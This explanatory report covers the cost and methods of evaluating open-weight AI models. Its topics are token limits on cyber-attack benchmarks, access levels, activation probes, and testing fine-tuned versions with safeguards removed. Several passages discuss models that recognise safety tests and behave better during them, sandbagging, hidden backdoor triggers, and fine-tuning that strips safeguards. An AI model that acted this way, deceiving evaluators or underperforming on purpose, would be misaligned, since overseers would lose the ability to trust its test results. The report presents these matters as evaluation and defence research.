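Until late 2025, limits on the length of an attempt seemed fairly harmless, because many agents got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how this changed. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security capabilities, each ran their private cyber tasks with unusually high limits of 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Software summarised the earlier parts of each run so the agent could continue after filling its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once.

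About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of the same size takes about twice as many additional tokens as the last. If going from 5 to 10 million tokens adds four points, the next four points require another 10 million tokens and the four after that another 20 million.

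Runs under the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $3,500. Government institutes can easily afford this and a funded university group probably can too, but it is a lot for someone paying out of their own pocket.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of token limits on a model's time horizon. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete 80% of the time. For the strongest models, the estimated horizon on short cyber tasks was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. An evaluator who could only afford the lower limit would have reported a horizon one-seventh as long.

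The difference arises because longer tasks need more tokens even when everything goes well. AISI looked at the cheapest successful run on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, and found that:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. An hour of human work takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week takes billions. A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tend to be the most worrying. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

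### Where extra tokens help

Not every test needs a large budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model attempted each task ten times, five times with feedback on whether each answer was correct and five times without. The table compares the usual limits in published evaluations with the higher limits in this study.

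| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

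The averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The usual limits on the two software benchmarks were already high, so the small gains there don't show that a low limit is safe. AISI reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, so an evaluator with little money loses almost nothing by keeping to that limit.

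McFadyen and colleagues scored generously, letting a model submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counting the task as solved if any of them was right. These scores may overstate how useful the model would be to a doctor or a mathematician, who can't always tell which of several answers is correct. They are less likely to overstate its usefulness to an attacker, who can usually test whether an exploit works.

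Other studies found that extra compute can stop improving results. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the performance of ten leading models plateaued as their runs grew longer. Making several attempts also helped less than expected, because the agents often failed to pick out their own correct answer. The study left out the methods AISI relied on to compress earlier parts of a run, which may explain part of the disagreement.

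Even within cybersecurity, the effect of a larger budget depends on the task. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, a test of attacking skills, but brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, where agents investigate attacks by searching security logs. Agents used the extra budget on Cybench to explore further and recover from mistakes, while on BOTS v1 they often kept searching after missing the one field or check they needed.

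An evaluator can measure the effect of lower token limits without paying for separate runs. The record of one long attempt shows whether the agent had succeeded by 1 million, 5 million or 10 million tokens, so a single set of long runs gives the score at every smaller limit. Short runs can't show what would have happened later, but the evaluator can check how many attempts were stopped by the limit. If many were, the score probably understates what the model can do, and if none were, a higher limit would not have changed the score.

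Evaluators who use long runs usually have to cut something else. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports an experiment with four agents, five sessions per problem and a target of 100 million tokens per session. To fit their computing budget, the researchers used only 14 problems, which still required 280 sessions and up to 28 billion tokens. The experiment can show how agents improve over a long run, but 14 problems are too few to represent all the work an agent might do.

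### How a 70-message limit changed the results

*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* gives the clearest example with open-weight models. CTI-REALM tests how well agents write attack-detection rules, and it normally allows 70 agent messages per task. An agent that runs out of messages before submitting its work scores zero on the task, even if it has already passed some stages.

DeepSeek-v4-flash reached the message limit on 12 of its 50 tasks and scored 0.51 overall. Google's Gemma-4-31B never reached the limit and scored 0.52, so the two models looked equally good. With enough messages to finish every task, DeepSeek-v4-flash scored 0.62, while Gemma's score stayed the same. If DeepSeek's scores on the other 38 tasks did not change, its average on the 12 unfinished tasks rose from zero to about 0.46.

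The limit made less difference among the best models. With 70 messages, Kimi K3 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.01, well within the margin of error. With 300, GLM-5.3-flash led Kimi K3 by about 0.03. But a separate run of GLM-5.3-flash, made entirely with the 300-message limit, scored 0.70 instead of 0.74, which would have put it third. The higher limit clearly corrected DeepSeek-v4-flash's score, but it didn't establish which model was best.

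Raising the message limit was cheap, increasing the cost of testing Kimi K3 from $27 to $32. For ten of the models, including Kimi K3, the researchers reran only the attempts that had hit the limit and kept the rest, since more messages could not have changed a finished attempt.

Rerunning interrupted attempts from the beginning may slightly favour the model, because an attempt that went badly gets a fresh start. GLM-5.3-flash once used 250 messages on each of two tasks without finishing, then completed the same tasks in 91 and 60 messages on a new try. Continuing the interrupted attempts from where they stopped would avoid this problem.

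### The government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The British and American institutes have far more money than most evaluators, but they also cut back their tests of open-weight models. The table shows the main cyber tests.

| Evaluator and model | Test | Size | Limit per attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 70 tasks, 5 attempts each | 2.5 million tokens | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 |
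| AISI, GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | 10 attempts | 100 million tokens | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench | 41 tasks | 300 messages | 21.4% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | ExploitBench | 41 tasks | Not given | 32% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 10 attempts | 100 million tokens | 17 of 32 steps on average, 1 full success |

On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of The Last Ones, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench. They became able to run any code they chose on the target in about 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. If the tasks were a random sample of similar vulnerabilities, a model with no successes in 41 tries could still have a true success rate of up to about 7%.

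Ten attempts at the simulated attack also leave a lot of uncertainty. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%. Ten attempts are enough to distinguish Kimi K3 from the best closed model, which succeeded seven times, but they give little information about how often an attacker using Kimi K3 would succeed.

The token limit adds another kind of uncertainty. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Kimi K3 might therefore have done better with a higher limit, although two of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on The Last Ones had stopped improving by 100 million tokens.

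Evaluations are also cut for reasons other than money. UK AISI and CAISI ran only selected tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted before its weights were released. Their IRT estimate of its overall cyber ability used a single benchmark, while the estimates for other models drew on more tasks in more areas, so the Kimi K3 estimate has a wider margin of error. CAISI had also used IRT in its GLM-5.2 report, where it estimated from a subset of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro would score 32% on a set of security puzzles.

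Scores from different reports may not be directly comparable. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in early July 2026, but the joint assessment later that month scored it at 24%. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is about 8 points using the newer score and 11 using the older one. The standard error in the first report was only 0.9 points, so a change in the test setup is a more likely explanation for the difference than chance alone.

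Token limits can be hard to compare too. For some tests, CAISI counts output tokens in full, new input at 23% and all input at a further 2%. Suppose an agent writes 0.1 million tokens and reads 10 million, of which only 0.5 million are new and the rest are earlier text that it has to read again. A simple count gives 10.1 million tokens. CAISI's count gives:

0.1 + (0.23 × 0.5) + (0.02 × 10) = 0.415 million

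Under CAISI's limit of 1 million weighted tokens, this agent could use about 24 million ordinary tokens, so the limit is not stricter than AISI's 2.5 million.

Some evaluators publish too little about their budgets for readers to compare results properly. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the model solved three short tasks but none of the longer attack scenarios. In those, it often completed an early stage but failed to build on it. This agrees with AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 did worse on long attacks. But Irregular doesn't give a token limit or a number of attempts, so readers can't tell how much of the failure was due to the model and how much to the budget.

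### Is the same limit fair to every model?

AISI says its setup "likely slightly underestimates open weight models' maximum capability", because it did not adapt its methods to get the best out of them. Small changes in setup can affect scores. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics when CAISI tested it without the prompt that Z.ai recommends.

The main argument for a fixed setup is that it treats every model alike. If all models have the same number of tokens, a higher score can't be due to a larger budget. AISI says that limits keep tests affordable and comparable, and ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* gives comparability as the reason for the 2.5-million-token limit. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used all 96 of its cyber tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before, which is some evidence that the comparison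 under the lower limit was sound.

If the limit lowers every model's score equally, the comparison between models is still fair. That is a good defence of AISI's estimate that open-weight models are several months behind, but a weaker defence of any claim about what GLM-5.2 can't do, because all the scores would be too low.

The same token limit may also hold back some models more than others. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gained more from extra tokens, so a low limit could hurt the strongest closed models most and make open-weight models look closer to them than they are. The lack of special preparation for open-weight models has the opposite effect. AISI's check at 50 million tokens suggests that the token limit did not distort this comparison much, but there is no similar check on the effect of better preparation.

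It also matters whether a fair comparison gives each model equal tokens or equal money. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run of The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Giving each model ten attempts shows which is more capable, but it may understate the danger of the cheaper model.

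Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the limit on each attempt is so low that almost every attempt fails, and it rises again when the limit is so high that hopeless attempts continue for too long. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, so if a full attempt costs between $30 and $300, depending on caching, the cost per success was between $300 and $3,000. With only one success, repeating the test could easily change this figure several-fold.

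McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal budgets, over a wide range of budgets, and publishing the whole curve. This costs almost nothing extra for evaluators who can afford one set of long runs.

### Will falling prices solve the problem?

Prices are falling so quickly that waiting may seem sensible. Cottier (2025) found in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, though he was unsure whether the trend would continue at that pace. Even at the slowest rate, a score that costs $60 to reach today would cost less than $7 in a year.

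Cottier argued that thorough and timely testing of the newest capabilities would cost perhaps millions of dollars per year. That figure is a rough estimate from a short talk, and it covers the frontier as a whole. A single evaluator testing one open-weight model would need much less.

The two claims are compatible because they concern different costs. The price of reaching a fixed score falls because newer, cheaper models can reach it. A safety evaluator, however, has to test a particular new model, with tests hard enough to find its limits.

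By a rough calculation, the cost of reaching a fixed score can fall while the cost of testing the newest models rises. AISI estimated that the time horizon of frontier models on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase per year. Given the relationship between task length and tokens, a test that keeps up with this trend needs about 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year. Suppose a test costs $10,000 today, the price of a fixed score falls 9-fold in a year, and the newest models still cost the same per token. In a year, reaching today's score with a cheaper model would cost about $1,100, but testing the newest model just as thoroughly would cost $35,000 to $59,000. The increase would be smaller if newer models used fewer tokens per task, as they already do on some benchmarks.

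Tests also tend to become cheap around the time they stop being informative. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91% and Mythos Preview at 93% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. On ExploitBench, which takes far more work to run, the scores were 21% and 57%. An evaluator who relied on GPQA-Diamond alone would have concluded that the two models were almost equally capable.

Falling prices still let evaluators of open-weight models repeat older tests more often, use cheaper judge models and give inexpensive models much longer runs. At AISI's estimate of $1.19 per run, ten attempts at The Last Ones with DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost about $12, which almost anyone could afford. But lower token prices don't make new tasks cheaper to design.

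Lower prices help attackers as well. If the cost of a given level of ability falls 9-fold in a year, an attack that costs $85 in compute today will cost about $9.40 next year. An evaluator who sets the token limit by what an ordinary attacker can afford now will underestimate what that attacker will soon be able to afford. Expensive tests are useful partly because they reveal abilities that will later be cheap to use.

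Waiting for lower prices is also impractical when a developer is about to publish a model's weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Even if prices fell 900-fold per year, the top of Cottier's range, they would have fallen by less than 20% in those 11 days.

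## Tests that need the weights and not only an API

Nearly every test described so far uses only text inputs and outputs, so a hosted API is enough. Open weights also let evaluators examine the model's internals and train it further. Evaluators who can afford only an API can't do most of this, so they have little more access than they would to a closed model.

### What a text-only API leaves out

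When a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A text-only API returns the chosen tokens but not the activations or the probabilities behind each choice.

Losing the probabilities makes tests more expensive. Suppose a model picks the right letter 90% of the time on half of a benchmark's multiple-choice questions and 50% of the time on the other half, for an expected score of 70%. An evaluator who samples one answer per question sees only right or wrong, and the variance of each result is:

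0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

An evaluator who can read the probability of the right letter gets 0.9 or 0.5 for each question, with a variance of:

½ × (0.9 − 0.7)² + ½ × (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04

The second evaluator therefore needs only about a fifth as many questions for the same margin of error. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to let outside evaluators see log-probabilities, the logarithms of these numbers. The saving is smaller for reasoning models, because the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning before it, which varies from run to run.

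Probabilities also help measure rare behaviour. If a model has a 0.2% chance of starting its reply to a harmful request with "Sure", an evaluator needs about 1,500 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once. An evaluator with the full probabilities can read off the 0.2% after one pass through the prompt. This only partly measures how often the model complies, since it can agree in other words or start with "Sure" and then refuse. Some hosts return probabilities for the few most likely tokens, but a token at 0.2% may not be among them.

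Evaluators with the weights can also calculate gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes using gradients to look for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token triggers, far too many to try as prompts.

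Finally, an API doesn't guarantee a fixed version of the model, and its customers can identify the version only by the model's name. Someone who downloads the weights can publish a checksum (a short code calculated from the files) so that a second group can confirm it has the same files.

### Training a probe, step by step

Tlaie and Farrell describe most outside testing as "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". This method is weak if the model can recognise a safety test and behave better during it. An evaluator with access to the model's activations can check whether they distinguish tests from ordinary use, without relying on the model's answers.

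The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. For a list of activations h, a simple probe calculates:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here p is the estimated probability that the prompt is a test, w is a list of weights, one per activation, and b is a constant. It is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory. With invented numbers, the work might go like this:

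1. The evaluator collects 500 prompts from safety tests and 500 from real use, matches them for topic and length, and labels them 1 and 0.
2. The model reads each prompt once, without writing a reply, and the evaluator saves the activations for the last token at one middle layer. If there are 8,000 numbers per prompt at two bytes each, the whole set takes up 16 megabytes.
3. The evaluator uses 800 of the prompts to find the w and b that best predict the labels. This takes seconds on a laptop.
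4. The probe classifies the other 200 prompts. If it gets 180 right, its accuracy is 90%, give or take about 4 points.

Only the last figure, the accuracy on the 200 prompts not used for training, is informative. A probe with 8,000 weights can almost always fit 800 training prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random. High accuracy on the other 200 could still reflect a superficial difference between the prompts, such as more formal language in the safety tests. The evaluator can check for this by training another classifier on the words alone, and by trying the probe on a benchmark that wasn't used to train it.

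A good probe shows that information is present in the model's activations, but not that it affects the reply. To test that, the evaluator has to change the activations during a run and see whether the reply changes. Tlaie and Farrell cite research that used this approach to study gender bias in small language models. Charnock and colleagues suggest that probes may also help identify sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

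The calculation takes little compute. Sending a thousand 500-token prompts to Kimi K3's API would cost $1.50 in input tokens. But a text-only API doesn't return activations, so the evaluator needs enough GPUs to hold all 2.8 trillion weights, even if the job takes only minutes.

### Why the released version is not the only one to test

A company that runs a closed model can test the system its customers will use. Users can train an open-weight model further, and the result may behave very differently from the version the developer tested. For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues recommend in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that developers assess a range of possible later versions before release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2.

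Some users remove safeguards on purpose, and others weaken them by accident when they adapt a model to ordinary work. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a model's safety properties do not automatically carry over to derived versions, and proposes a checklist that includes comparing each new version with the original. Users who lack the skill to change a model can still obtain an unsafe one because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one capable team can publish it for everyone else to download.

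A refusal by the original model is therefore weak evidence about the worst that could follow from its release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment has to include harmful further training. Tse and colleagues say tests that include such training give a tighter upper bound on what someone could extract from the weights, but that bound isn't guaranteed, because failing to make a model dangerous with one budget and one set of data doesn't prove that nobody else could.

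OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b are the best-known example. The company trained a version for harmful use, measured what it could do, and asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers saw a draft paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered highly urgent.

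In its review, METR (2025) asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which results had not passed the comparison baseline, and OpenAI responded by adding a new test of the same kind of laboratory troubleshooting. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of its most urgent points. The reviewers could improve the method, but OpenAI still ran the tests itself, whereas in an independent evaluation an outside group would train and test the model.

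Casper and colleagues report that researchers who propose safeguards against harmful training often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other groups tested such safeguards, the best lasted for only several hundred training steps. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one step can use many examples, but they suggest that developers' own tests can be too easy, which is some reason to want independent ones.

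### How training multiplies the cost

Testing modified versions adds a training bill and repeats the evaluation for every version:

cost = number of versions × (training cost + evaluation cost)

Testing one fine-tuned version of a model is rarely enough. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured how harmful models were after further training on ordinary data. The scores varied even between models that differed only in their random seed (the number that determines the random choices made during training). The choice of data and the length of training also affected the scores.

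Suppose an evaluator trains a version of a model for every combination of three datasets, three settings and five seeds, or 45 versions in total. Casper and colleagues estimate that one harmful modification may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. At $30 each, training all 45 would cost $1,350. Running AISI's long cyber tasks on them, at about $3,500 per version, would cost about $157,500 more.

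Training the largest models would cost much more than this, since training needs more memory than inference. Tse and colleagues find the high cost somewhat reassuring, because it limits who can modify such models for harm. But it also limits evaluators, who are in a worse position than attackers because an attacker can stop after one success, while an evaluator who wants to call a model safe has to keep trying different approaches.

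Nobody yet knows which approaches an evaluator can safely skip. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing "computationally prohibitive" and note that safeguards that withstand one kind of modification can fail against another. Two recent toolkits automate part of the work, but neither covers the full range.

Testing a smaller model from the same family is cheaper, but it may give false reassurance. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. A small model could therefore look nearly harmless without its safeguards when the large one would not.

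Thousands of modified models are already online. Casper and colleagues list testing them at scale as an unsolved problem, because the models differ in design and new ones appear constantly. Even Hugging Face can struggle to find those that break its rules.

Screening small open-weight models once might be affordable. If there are 5,000 of them, and each needs an hour on one $4-an-hour GPU to load and answer 300 harmful requests, the total is $20,000, excluding judging. A model that refuses all 300 probably complies with fewer than 1% of similar requests. But training and testing 45 further versions of each model would require 225,000 more evaluations, which would cost $900,000 in GPU time, excluding training.

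A more realistic plan is to spend the most on testing the models that could do the most harm. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier and use simplified evaluations for those well below it. They also recommend repeating the relevant tests after a material change, such as to the training data or tools, so that developers don't rely on old results.

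### What developers have published

Few developers appear to do this work. In a RAND review, Paskov and colleagues examined 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. They started from the premise that existing evaluation methods, mostly designed for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights. They proposed "proportional evaluation" for open-weight models and compared developers' practices with four criteria. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

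An earlier, narrower review by Casper and colleagues found a similar pattern. They read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025, and only the gpt-oss report described tests of harmful modification. They caution that a developer may have run tests without mentioning them. The two reviews are not fully independent because Stephen Casper worked on both, but anyone can check the underlying reports.

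Z.ai's GLM-4.5 was one of the nine model families whose reports included no such tests. The framework that Z.ai co-wrote in November 2026 describes them as a necessary step before releasing weights. If Z.ai follows the framework, outside evaluators will have more to check, but they will still need funding to do so.

### Which route gives which level of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see some of the internals, such as log-probabilities or certain activations, or train the model on chosen data. White-box access includes all activations and gradients, and lets the evaluator change the training objective.

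The table applies these categories to the ways of running an open-weight model.

| Route | Depth of access | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Own hardware | White-box | Unpublished training data and internal test results |
| Rented GPUs | White-box | The same, plus control of the physical machines |
| Hosted API with log-probabilities or training | Partly grey-box | Most activations and gradients, and control of the engine |
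| Text-only API, from the developer or another host | Black-box | All internals, further training and a guaranteed fixed version |

An ordinary customer of a closed model is in much the same position as someone in the bottom row. Some closed models offer more than a text-only API. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI has at times provided log-probabilities and that customers could train GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service. An API user of an open-weight model can switch hosts more easily, but another text-only host reveals nothing more about the model's internals.

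Government institutes can get closed models with the safeguards switched off, so they may have better access to those models than an API customer has to an open-weight model. Someone using Kimi K3 through a host, for example, may not be able to remove the host's filters.

Charnock and colleagues also define three overall access levels, which cover information and time as well as access to the model. The lowest, AL1, combines black-box access with basic information about training and safeguards. It also includes versions of the model without safety training and at least 20 business days for testing, the minimum appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice. AL2 adds grey-box access and more detail about the developer's methods. AL3 adds white-box access, a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports.

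By this standard, a text-only API doesn't reach even AL1. Downloading the weights doesn't necessarily give an evaluator AL3, because the developer may have published almost nothing about the training data. The evaluator can take as long as they like, but can usually start only after release.

Still, white-box access is rare enough to be valuable. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model. Much of what researchers know about testing a model's internals therefore comes from work on open-weight models by people who could afford the hardware to load them.

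### Using someone else's GPUs without losing the internals

An evaluator doesn't always need a private copy of the model. Tlaie and Farrell use "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which outsiders can run whatever analysis they want on a model without copying its weights. They wanted to protect closed developers' secrets. Open-weight models don't need that protection, but the same arrangement can save money because many groups can share one loaded copy.

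The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) works this way. It is a research project led by Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Researchers write an experiment using its NNsight software and send it to NDIF's machines, which run the model and return the requested activations. Researchers can also change activations during a run. The probe described earlier would need little more than a laptop if NDIF hosted the right model. Its early service included the 405-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

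Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker, a remote training service, in October 2025. Users supply the data, control the training steps from their own code, and can download the resulting weights. The company runs the GPUs and charges by the token. The models available at launch ranged from small versions of Llama and Qwen to one with 235 billion weights. Tinker trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged, so a failed attempt to change a model's behaviour doesn't show that training all the weights would fail too.

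Shared services make the most sense for short jobs. If 40 groups each need a large model for 15 minutes, one machine could serve them all in 10 hours. If each group rented its own machine for an hour, together they would pay for 40 hours and spend some of that time loading the weights.

However, an evaluator can use only the models that a service carries, and the service may not carry a newly released model in the weeks when results would be most useful. The operator also chooses the software and decides which experiments to allow. This especially limits tests of harmful modification, since a training service may reasonably refuse to help make a model more dangerous. An evaluator with a legitimate reason to run such a test would then need the operator's permission or their own GPUs.

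## Running a very large model on rented GPUs

An evaluator who needs access to a model's internals and has no shared service to use must rent enough GPUs to load the whole model. The number of GPUs, and therefore the hourly bill, depends on the model's size.

### How much memory a model needs

The weights take up:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 5.6 TB at 16 bits each, a common choice for training. Moonshot released most of them in MXFP4, a format that uses 4 bits per parameter plus an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters. At that average of 4.25 bits per parameter, the whole model would fill about 1.49 TB. The files that Hyperstack, a GPU rental company, downloaded came to 1.56 TB because Moonshot left some parts of the model at 16 bits.

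The GPUs also need working memory for the text in progress, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess all of it for each new token. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), from LMSYS, the group behind the inference engine SGLang, puts this at about 27 KB per token, plus a fixed 54 MB per request on each GPU when eight GPUs share the model. Each GPU usually keeps its own copy of the per-token data, so a request of one million tokens, the most K3 accepts, takes up about 27 GB on every GPU.

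An Nvidia H200 GPU has 141 GB of memory, so a standard machine with eight of them has 1,128 GB. To fit K3 on one machine, an evaluator would have to compress the weights to less than 3.2 bits per parameter, which could change the model's behaviour. Two machines have 2,256 GB, enough for the weights and some text.

A user's report on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page describes running K3 on 16 H200 GPUs in July 2026. The weights took up about 103 GB per GPU. After a safety margin and other working memory, each GPU had about 8 GB left for text, enough for 308,608 tokens across all requests. That could hold 54 requests of 5,700 tokens each, but only three of 100,000. Agents often accumulate 100,000 tokens in a long task, so an evaluator with this hardware could run only a few agents at once. LMSYS describes a layout that divides the text among the GPUs instead of copying it to each one, which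 raised the capacity of eight newer GPUs from 1.5 million to 12.2 million tokens.

### Why the unused experts still need memory

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer contains 896 small networks, called experts, and a router that picks 16 of them for each token. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), about 104 billion parameters are active for each token, less than 4% of the total.

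It would be much cheaper to load only those 104 billion parameters, but the next token will probably need different ones. If the router chose at random, the share of a layer's experts used at least once in n tokens would be:

1 − (1 − 16/896)ⁿ

If a router chose experts at random, the share of experts used would reach 99% after about 260 tokens, roughly the length of a long paragraph. Real routers don't choose at random, but developers train them to spread the work among the experts, so a long answer will still use most of the model.

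Keeping the experts on a disk and fetching them when needed would be very slow. At 4 bits each, 104 billion parameters take up 52 GB. A fast disk that reads 10 GB per second could take up to five seconds to read them for each token, so a 10,000-token answer could take 14 hours.

The design therefore saves computation but not memory. That suits a company with thousands of customers, who share the cost of one loaded copy, but an evaluator working alone has to pay for all of it.

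### The bill for Kimi K3

Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, priced the H200 at $4.56 per GPU-hour on 7 September 2026, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). At that price, sixteen H200s cost about $73 an hour to rent. Renting them for a week costs about $12,300, nearly a third of what Kapoor and colleagues spent on all their agent runs.

Other GPUs can run K3. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, another inference engine, gives the minimum as eight Nvidia B300s or 16 B200s. Spheron (2026), a GPU marketplace, lists a set-up with 32 of the older H100s. The table combines these set-ups with the September price and later prices from Spheron and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Interruptible rentals are cheaper because the owner can take the machine back at any time.

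| Set-up | Total memory | Price per GPU-hour (2026) | Per hour | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H200 | 2.3 TB | $4.56 (7 September) | $73 | $12,300 |
| 16 B200 | 2.9 TB | $9.52 (28 November) | $152 | $25,600 |
| 8 B300 | 2.3 TB | $10.85 (28 November) | $87 | $14,600 |
| 8 B300, interruptible | 2.3 TB | $6.74 (12 November) | $54 | $9,100 |
| 32 H100, interruptible | 2.6 TB | $2.20 (12 November) | $70 | $11,800 |

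The B300 costs the most per hour, but eight of them have enough memory to hold the model in a single machine. At the November prices, eight B300s were much cheaper than 16 B200s. The H200 figure is from September and may now be too low.

The user with 16 H200s showed that a single evaluator can run K3 on a quarter of the number of chips Moonshot recommended. According to Northflank (2026), a cloud company, Moonshot recommended at least 64 GPUs or similar chips and had published no minimum as of 17 July. GMI Cloud, which rents out GPU clusters, presented the recommendation as a requirement for self-hosting. Using 64 or more may be good advice for a company with many customers.

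LMSYS used 64 GB300s, close relatives of the B300, for 12 hours to improve K3's mathematics by training a small set of added weights. At the B300 price of 28 November, a run like this would cost about $8,300. Training 45 versions, as in the earlier example of testing for harmful modification, would cost about $375,000 before any testing. Removing safeguards may take much less training than improving mathematics, but even one hour on 64 GPUs would cost nearly $700.

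### A model that fits on one GPU

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters, so at 4 bits per parameter it needs roughly 60 GB of memory. It fits on a single 80 GB H100, which Ornn priced at $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026. Renting one for a week costs about $550, less than a twentieth of the cost of running K3 on H200s.

The small model also needs no fast network between machines, and mistakes cost much less. Four hours spent fixing a configuration file costs $13 on one H100 and $292 on 16 H200s.

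Older hardware may be cheaper still. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimated the cost of running gpt-oss-120b at rental prices of 1 September 2026. On the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, a million output tokens cost $0.12 if the GPU was always busy and $0.29 under more ordinary conditions. On the H200, they cost $0.35 and $0.98. The figures for different GPUs come from different test set-ups, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Evaluators seldom mind waiting an extra hour for answers, so with a small model they can use whichever GPU is cheapest.

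### When renting beats an API

Renting is cheaper than an API only if the evaluator processes enough tokens in each hour of rental:

break-even (millions of tokens per hour) = hourly rent ÷ API price per million tokens

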